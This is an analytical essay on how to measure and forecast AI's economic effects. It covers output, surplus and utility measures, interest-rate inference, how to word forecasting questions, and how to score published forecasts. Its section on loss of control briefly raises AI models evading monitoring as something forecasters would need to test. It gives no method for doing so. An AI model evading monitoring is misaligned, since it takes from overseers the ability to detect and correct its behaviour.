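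Autoflation is a price index for a fixed basket, so it has the same limitation as Wentworth's old baskets of goods. Once AI can do a $200 project for $10, autoflation measures a 95 percent saving on that project. Making the AI another thousand times cheaper would add less than 5 percentage points.

Both tests can detect an ability before anyone sells it, including in unreleased models. GDP and surplus combine what AI can do with its price, how many people use it and what they would pay. The best automation rate rose more than sixteenfold in 13 months, a change that no one could have inferred from American productivity growth.

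The tests leave out much of what determines AI's effects. The Remote Labor Index excludes physical work, teamwork and anything that requires talking to the client, so a score of 100 percent would not mean that AI could do every remote job. An AI with a time horizon of 27 hours fails at half of the tasks of that length. If a project required ten such tasks in a row and no one corrected any mistakes, the AI would complete it about once in 1,000 attempts.

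Results on tasks with easily checked answers may not carry over to other tasks. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics, where companies can easily check answers and train models on the results. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six leading models real tasks from Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees.

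Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares time horizons extrapolated from models' general capability scores with those observed in research at OpenAI and Google. At an 80 percent success rate, the extrapolated horizons are 33 and 41 times too long. A forecaster therefore can't treat 27 hours on a test as 27 hours of an employee's work. The ratios don't show that METR mismeasured its own tasks, because messy research tasks differ from METR's in many ways.

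### Loss of control and military advantage

For questions about loss of control, the most useful measure is how much AI speeds up AI research, because faster research leaves less time to notice and fix problems. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast would be unsurprising. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. Partly for this reason, Lifland and colleagues now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, meaning that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI.

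This measure should change before a loss of control, and it has already changed while growth in output remains ordinary. Consumer surplus leaves out AI that companies use internally, and estimates of utility would reflect a loss of control only if people saw it coming. But fast research doesn't imply that people are losing control, so a forecaster also needs tests of whether models can evade monitoring. The evidence is also hard for outsiders to check. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), to avoid helping other AI developers.

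Military advantage depends on what a country's AI can do that its rivals' cannot. The best measures are the size of the country's lead and tests of militarily useful abilities, such as breaking into computer networks. Sales are a poor guide to both. For example, Anthropic's Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, but Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, and organisations have to apply for access to Mythos. Revenue from Mythos would not show how much damage an army could do with it.

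Tests should reveal a new advantage before anyone uses it, unless governments keep the results secret. Output matters more in a long war, when each side has to replace what it loses. Even then, production of chips, drones, steel and electricity is a better measure than GDP. If a country's GDP rises because its people buy more of something like Trammell's string quartets, its army gains little.

### Living standards, wages and tax revenue

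Trammell recommends judging living standards by an improved version of the utility measure that he and Jones calculate from interest rates and the value of a statistical life. Real GDP can mislead when possible futures differ in which goods exist, and adding up the surpluses from separate products doesn't measure living standards.

The utility measure could in principle move before living standards do, because it covers the rest of a person's life. People would pay more to stay alive if they came to expect AI to make them healthier and richer, and less if they came to expect a catastrophe. But new estimates are so infrequent that forecasters will probably learn of a change only after it has happened. They can also learn little from an average about people who lose their jobs.

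Labour's share of income is the important measure for wages. Suppose output doubles while labour's share falls from 60 to 25 percent. If the number of workers stays the same, average pay falls by 17 percent. Tax revenue also depends on labour's share. If the government taxes labour income at 30 percent and capital income at 15 percent, its revenue rises by 56 percent, much less than output.

Governments collect taxes and repay debts in money, so nominal income matters too. In the same example, if prices fell by half and nominal income stayed the same, tax revenue in dollars would fall by 22 percent and the national debt would be harder to repay, even though real output had doubled. Consumer surplus isn't useful here, because governments can't tax the value that people get from a free chatbot.

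Hiring may change before wages do. By August 2026, AI agents at Anthropic were working six hours for every hour an employee worked, counting only agents that people used interactively. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that employees were producing more, that junior technical jobs made up a smaller share of hiring, and that human attention had become the bottleneck. Even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced. One unusual company can't show what will happen elsewhere, but forecasters can track hiring by level of experience in many industries.

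Scores on tests of AI's abilities change even earlier, but they don't show whether wages will rise or fall. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a study with Upwork, found that freelance projects related to AI had larger budgets and involved more hours. AI can therefore replace freelancers in some projects while creating demand for them in others.

### Physical resources and how strange the world will feel

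Trammell would track energy consumption to measure the spending of what he calls "the cosmic endowment", the energy and matter within humanity's reach. A joule doesn't depend on prices or tastes, so the total doesn't change with the choice of base year or the order in which goods appear. Real output can grow rapidly without a comparable rise in resource use. In Korinek and McKelvey's estimates for 2025, the American AI sector's electricity bill doubled while its quality-adjusted output rose more than twentyfold.

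Energy use also has a physical limit, which makes long forecasts easier to check. The Earth absorbs roughly 6,000 times as much power from sunlight as people now use. Energy use would reach that level in nearly 300 years if it grew 3 percent a year, and in about 33 years if it grew 30 percent a year. A forecast of 30 percent growth in output for half a century therefore implies that the economy will need much less energy for each unit of output, or will get energy from space. Energy use rises only as the economy uses resources, but plans for power stations and data centres give some warning. Energy use is almost useless as a measure of welfare, since a more efficient lamp gives the same light for less electricity.

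How strange the future will feel is the hardest of these questions to measure. Trammell disagreed with Wentworth's proposal to judge it by valuing future output at today's prices. In his example, someone finds a way to make caviar very cheaply next year, and someone else invents a car that runs on it. If caviar now costs $2,000 a kilogram and a car burns a kilogram a day, each driver would add $730,000 a year to GDP at today's prices, over eight times American output per person, even though the streets would look much the same as before.

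Trammell tentatively prefers ordinary, chain-weighted GDP growth for this purpose, as long as a good's share of spending roughly matches its share of people's attention. Drivers would pay no more for caviar than they now pay for petrol, so caviar would have a small weight. Path dependence is less of a problem here, because how wild a transition feels can depend on the path the economy takes, even if it ends up in the same place.

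Spending doesn't reflect attention when a product is free. Someone who talks to a free chatbot for two hours a day spends an eighth of their waking time on it but no money. Weighting changes by hours instead of dollars would count this use, but time-use surveys are less frequent than the national accounts. Either measure changes at about the same time as the feeling it represents, so neither gives much warning.

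The table gives the best measure for each question and when it is likely to move relative to the event.

| Question | Best measure | When it moves | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | How much AI speeds up AI research, with tests of monitoring | Probably before | Companies hold the evidence |
| Military advantage | Tests of military abilities and the lead over rivals | Before | Governments may keep results secret |
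| Living standards | Utility estimated from the VSL and interest rates | Could move before, but estimates come late | Very sensitive to the interest rate |
| Wages | Labour's share of income, with hiring by experience | Hiring before, labour's share at the same time | Early evidence comes from few companies |
| Tax revenue | Nominal income from labour and capital | At the same time | Depends on tax law |
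| Use of physical resources | Energy consumption | At the same time | Says little about welfare |
| How strange the world feels | Chained real GDP growth, or changes weighted by hours | At the same time | Spending and time only approximate attention |

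## How to write, compare and score forecasts of AI's economic effect

Two forecasters who both choose output as their measure can still be forecasting different things. Published estimates of AI's economic effect range from less than 1 percent to 23 percent, but the lowest is a total gain over ten years and the highest is growth in a single year.

### Three forecasts on one scale

The lowest estimate comes from the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu. His paper *The simple macroeconomics of AI* predicts that AI will raise total factor productivity by at most 0.66 percent over ten years. (An earlier version had 0.71 percent.) He gets this by multiplying the share of the economy's tasks that AI will affect, about 4.6 percent, by the average cost saving on those tasks, about 14.4 percent. He then lowers the figure to under 0.53 percent, because the early evidence comes from tasks that are easy to learn.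 His estimate for GDP is larger because higher productivity also encourages investment. MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?* puts it at 1.1 to 1.6 percent over the decade.

Acemoglu leaves new tasks out of his productivity estimate and treats welfare separately. Using research on social media, he calculates that new "manipulative" tasks could raise GDP by 2 percent while lowering welfare by 0.72 percent. On these figures, harmful uses of AI would add more to GDP than all the productive uses he counts. *Contra Acemoglu on AI* objects that he gives no reason to expect harmful new tasks to outweigh beneficial ones, or AI's harms to resemble those of social media. This objection weakens the welfare figure but not the point that output and welfare can move in opposite directions.

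The 23 percent comes from *GATE* (2025), a model by Epoch AI in which investment buys computing power, computing power automates tasks, and the extra output pays for more investment. AI workers can multiply far faster than people, so growth passes 20 percent a year once only about 30 percent of tasks are automated. Putting 30 percent into Acemoglu's formula would give a one-off gain of 4.3 percent. The results differ because his formula counts a fixed saving on each task, while in GATE the number of AI workers keeps growing.

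In GATE's default run, world output grows 23 percent in 2027. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, call this growth "extremely unlikely" and say they built the model for qualitative insights. The model calculates what an ideal planner would do, and that planner would have invested $25 trillion in AI in 2025, about a quarter of world output. Actual commitments were nearer $500 billion, so the 2027 figure assumes investment that didn't happen. Adding obstacles to investment and to workers changing jobs reduces growth to 12 percent at the point where 40 percent of tasks are automated. The model also treats consumption as a single quantity, so it can't include the effects of new goods that Trammell describes.

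In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked economists and others to forecast total growth in American real GDP, whatever its cause. The 69 economists' median forecast for 2030 was 2.5 percent a year, compared with about 2 percent in most official and private forecasts. They gave a 14 percent chance to a "rapid" scenario, in which AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030, and expected growth of 3.5 percent in 2050 if it happened. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the survey, reports that their 80 percent interval for that figure was 1 to 7 percent.

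Converting the forecasts to yearly effects on output growth makes them easier to compare.

| Forecast | As published | Effect on yearly output growth |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | US productivity 0.66% higher after ten years | 0.11 to 0.16 points |
| Economists, all things considered | US real GDP grows 2.5% a year in 2030 | 0.5 points above the usual forecasts, from all causes |
| Economists, rapid scenario | US real GDP grows 3.5% a year in 2050 | 1 point above their overall forecast |
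| GATE, default run | World output grows 23% in 2027 | About 20 points |

GATE's published number is 35 times Acemoglu's, but when both are converted to effects on yearly growth, GATE's is more than 100 times as large. The gap comes mainly from their different assumptions about how many tasks AI will take over, how fast digital workers multiply and how much people will invest. Karger and colleagues likewise found that experts disagreed about the long run mostly because they had different beliefs about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, not about how soon it would arrive.

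Forecasts are easy to confuse when some give a total gain and others an annual one. Karger and colleagues cite a Wharton estimate that AI will raise productivity and GDP by a total of 1.5 percent by 2035, and an OECD estimate of 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year for labour productivity. Over ten years, the OECD estimate adds up to between 4 and 14 percent.

The choice between productivity and GDP also matters. Wladawsky-Berger reports that in the rapid scenario, economists expected yearly growth in total factor productivity to rise by 1.5 points by 2050, from 1 to 2.5 percent, but GDP growth to rise by only 1.1 points, from 2.4 to 3.5 percent. Much of the difference is due to people leaving work, since the economists also expected labour force participation to fall from 62.6 to 55 percent. Acemoglu estimates that AI will add about 0.07 points to yearly productivity growth, so the comparable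 figure is the economists' 1.5-point rise in productivity growth.

Recent growth figures do little to show which forecast is right. The American economy grew 2.4 percent in 2025, below its average of about 3 percent since 1947, and the world economy is growing at about 3 percent. For GATE's forecast to be right, world growth would have to rise almost eightfold in 2027. Acemoglu's forecast adds only 0.16 points a year, and if yearly growth typically varies by 2 points, it would take at least 600 years of data to distinguish that from chance. Testing his forecast therefore means checking its inputs, such as the share of tasks affected and the savings on each.

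### What interest rates can forecast

A forecaster can also infer expectations from bond prices. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, start from the Euler equation. People who expect to be much richer have less reason to save, and so do people who expect to die. Lenders must then offer higher real interest rates (rates after inflation) to attract savings. In a simple version,

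r = ρ + δ + γg − γ²v/2.

Here ρ is the rate of time preference, δ the yearly risk of extinction, g expected consumption growth and v its variance. γ is the percentage by which marginal utility falls when consumption rises 1 percent. With logarithmic utility (γ = 1) and a time preference of 1 percent, growth of 1 percent implies a real interest rate of 2 percent, and growth of 30 percent implies 31 percent. In an earlier post, Chow and colleagues argued that because 30- to 50-year real rates were low, either transformative AI was far off or markets were badly wrong.

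The difficulty is that one rate fits many futures. With the same time preference and γ, each of these implies a real rate of 3 percent:

| What people expect | Calculation (percent) |
|---|---|
| Steady growth of 2% | 1 + 2 |
| Growth of 1% and a 1% yearly risk of extinction | 1 + 1 + 1 |
| Average growth of 10%, with a standard deviation of 40 points | 1 + 10 − 8 |
| Growth of 30%, but new goods keep marginal utility from falling more than 2% a year | 1 + 2 |

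Chow and colleagues acknowledge the exception for new goods, which comes from Trammell. They describe another exception for people who care only about how their consumption compares with other people's. Growth that raises everyone's consumption equally would not make such people less eager for money. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects more generally that economic growth "is not really one thing".

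Low rates are also compatible with a fair chance of explosive growth. Suppose investors give a 90 percent chance to ten years of 2 percent growth and a 10 percent chance to ten years of 30 percent growth. The ten-year real rate rises only from 3.0 to 4.0 percent, although average expected growth of 4.8 percent might suggest a rate of nearly 6 percent. The rise is small because extra money is worth little in the rich future, so that future has little influence on how much people save. Replacing the 10 percent chance of riches with a 10 percent chance of extinction within the decade gives almost the same rate, 4.1 percent.

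Actual rates have risen by about this much. *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r\*?* (Christensen and Rudebusch, 2026) reports that estimates of the long-run US real rate have risen by roughly 1 percentage point since 2020. The rate is still low. At the end of 2025, the median Federal Reserve policymaker projected a long-run interest rate of 3 percent and inflation of 2 percent, which implies a real rate of 1 percent.

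To see whether AI caused the rise, Christensen and Rudebusch added up the changes in their four estimates over the three days around each major AI release. The estimates fell by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 points. News about government borrowing accounted for about a fifth of the rise, and they call the rest a puzzle. A Reuters columnist suggests instead that long-term bond markets may finally be responding to plans for AI investment. That is hard to test against other explanations, since Econbrowser's *Major Shocks, Major Real Interest Rate Increases* (2026) shows that yields on inflation-protected bonds jumped after new tariffs and after the start of the US-Iran war.

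Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, studied 30 model releases and also found that yields fell, mainly around releases that led forecasters to expect general AI sooner. With γ at 2, they calculate that an average release lowered either expected consumption growth by 0.049 points a year or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome (extinction or limitless abundance) by 0.098 points. They also discuss why yields might fall even if investors expect faster growth. AI's gains might go to wealthy people who save much of their income in safe bonds, or might make the government more likely to repay its debts.

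The yields are good evidence that investors take AI seriously, but we can't tell from them what investors expect AI to do. A long-term real rate of 10 or 20 percent would be much more informative, because few ordinary causes could sustain it.

### Turning a topic into a question

A forecasting question should be worded so that two people who disagree about AI would resolve it the same way. "Will AI have transformed the US economy by 2035?" doesn't meet this standard. The writer first has to specify the event, since a boom in production, a fall in wages and a loss of human control need different measures.

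If the event is a boom in production, the natural series is the Bureau of Economic Analysis's chained real GDP. The writer should specify total or per-person GDP, because immigration can raise the total without raising the amount per person. A fallback is also useful, because some respondents to the survey of economists doubted that American GDP would still be a relevant measure after rapid AI progress, or that the United States would still exist.

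The bureau publishes several estimates for each quarter and keeps revising them for years. One change of base year lowered growth for 1982–88 by 0.3 percentage points a year, which is enough to reverse a close result. The question should name the release that will settle it and take every year's figure from that release, so that a change of method affects both the start and end of the period. A later release is more accurate but takes longer to settle the question. Anyone testing an old forecast should remember that the forecaster didn't have today's revised data.

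The threshold has to be one that growth is unlikely to reach by chance. If annual growth averages 2.5 percent and typically varies by 2 points, the chance that it reaches 5 percent in at least one of ten years is about two in three, even if AI has no effect. The chance that it averages at least 5 percent over a given five-year period is about 1 in 400.

A second measure can show when fast growth is only a rebound from a slump. In *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, an episode of the podcast Empiricrafting, the economists Seth Benzell and Andrey Fradkin put the chance of GATE's 2027 growth figure coming true at about 1 in 1,000. Benzell remarked that the easiest way to get such growth would be to destroy much of the economy the year before. On a smaller scale, American GDP grew about 6 percent in 2021 after shrinking in the pandemic. Requiring output to start from a record high would rule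 out such rebounds.

### One question in three measures

The table turns the question about 2035 into three questions that someone could resolve. The thresholds are judgement calls, but the question writer must set them in advance. The answer to each question is yes only if the threshold is met and the check passes.

| | Output | Surplus | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Real GDP in 2035 is at least 50% above 2030 | Americans' yearly consumer surplus from AI is at least $3 trillion in 2026 dollars | Expected lifetime utility is at least 50% higher than in 2026 |
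| Series | Bureau of Economic Analysis, chained | Stanford's survey question, with offers up to $5,000 a month in 2026 dollars | Growth of the VSL, plus 1%, minus the interest rate |
| Release | First to cover all of 2035, used for both years | First published total for 2035 | First estimate for 2035 that uses the same VSL method as for 2026 |
| Check | GDP in 2030 was a record high | The value of AI and search engines together has also risen | Average life satisfaction has also risen |

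The output threshold requires growth of 8.4 percent a year, while growth of 2.5 percent a year would raise GDP by only 13 percent in total. The utility threshold requires 4.6 percent a year, twice the average that Trammell and Jones estimate for 1940–2024. The utility calculation should use the interest rate they chose, one percentage point above the Treasury bill rate, because otherwise the resolver could determine the outcome by choosing the rate.

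The surplus version can't use Stanford's current limit of $500 a month. Even if all 206 million Americans aged 18 to 64 valued AI at that limit, the total would be $1.24 trillion a year, so the answer would be no however useful AI became. The check rules out a rise in surplus caused only by search engines getting worse.

Only the surplus version mentions AI. The others would also resolve yes if cheap fusion power caused the change. A writer who cares about the cause could add a condition on AI's share of spending or appoint a panel to judge whether AI caused the change.

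Now suppose that by 2035 most Americans have a free AI tutor, lawyer and medical adviser. The 230 million users would each want an average of $1,200 a month to give up these services, or $3.3 trillion a year in total. Real GDP has grown only 4 percent a year since 2030, or 22 percent in total, because the new services are free and houses and hospitals still take years to build. Meanwhile, many office workers have lost their jobs and fear they won't find new ones, and many people expect a war involving AI. After inflation, they would pay little more to avoid a risk of death than they would have in 2026. If the VSL grows 3 percent a year and the interest rate is 4 percent, lifetime utility doesn't grow. The answer is yes for surplus and no for output and utility.

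Two of these answers could reverse if companies and armies bought most of what AI produced. GDP might then pass its threshold while consumers' gains fell short of theirs.

### How the forecasts have scored so far

The usual way to score a probability is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the result, with yes counted as 1 and no as 0, so lower scores are better. In the first future above, someone who treated the three versions as one question and gave each a 20 percent chance would score 0.04 on output, 0.64 on surplus and 0.04 on utility, an average of 0.24. Someone who gave them 10, 60 and 20 percent, in that order, would average 0.07. Someone who answered only the original question could claim to be right whatever happened.

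In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026), who writes about AI, reviewed 18 months of forecasts and included his own mistakes. The public and superforecasters, who are chosen for their accuracy on past questions, underestimated AI the most. Experts did better, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

| Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
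| FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics | 32% by end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by end of 2025 |
| METR time horizon at 80% success | 3 hours by end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90bn by end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100bn by July 2026 |
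| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |

The largest miss was in mathematics. In December 2024, the median AI researcher in a survey of over 1,000 expected AI to solve a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054. OpenAI published an AI solution to one of those problems in September 2026. Todd had given AI a 7 percent chance of solving one by the end of 2027, a forecast that gets a Brier score of 0.86 if the question resolves yes.

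Scoring December forecasts in October makes underestimates easier to find, because a result that has already passed its forecast counts as a miss, while a shortfall can't be counted until December. For example, Todd thinks his forecast of $225 billion in revenue for leading AI companies may turn out too high. This bias can't explain a benchmark score three times the forecast, but it could matter where the forecast and the result are closer.

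Other reviews are more mixed. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median forecast for FrontierMath was 40 percent and the result was 40.7 percent, but forecasters were 20 points too low on a cybersecurity test. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) graded their own scenario of very rapid progress. They estimated that AI had advanced at about 65 percent of the predicted pace on measurable quantities, and later raised that estimate to about 75 percent. However, the scenario was too low on revenue. It put the largest AI company's annualized revenue at $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic's was around $65 billion.

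Benchmark and revenue questions were easier to resolve than questions about growth because their results appeared within weeks and the changes were too large to be noise. These questions still need careful wording. Epoch AI corrected a score on one computer-use test from 66.3 to 72.6 percent after publishing its review, which would have reversed the answer to a question with a threshold of 70 percent. Revenue figures for private companies depend on whether the companies count sales through partners in full.

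Todd reports that most forecasters expected AI to have no large effect on GDP by now, and they were right. But this result is little help in choosing between their longer-term forecasts. Acemoglu expects almost no effect for a decade, but someone who expects explosive growth in the 2030s could also have predicted no large effect by now. The revenue forecasts can't substitute for growth forecasts either, because $100 billion is only about a third of 1 percent of American GDP.

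The survey by Karger and colleagues should allow a better test in 2030, because respondents forecast growth separately for slow, moderate and rapid AI progress. Benchmarks and robot trials can help show which scenario came closest, and researchers can then compare growth with the forecasts for that scenario alone. If AI has matched the rapid scenario and GDP is growing at about 3.3 percent, the economists' median forecast for it, they will have been right about how the economy responds. If AI has progressed slowly and growth is 2.5 percent, their overall forecast will look just as accurate, but the result won't show how rapid progress would have affected growth.
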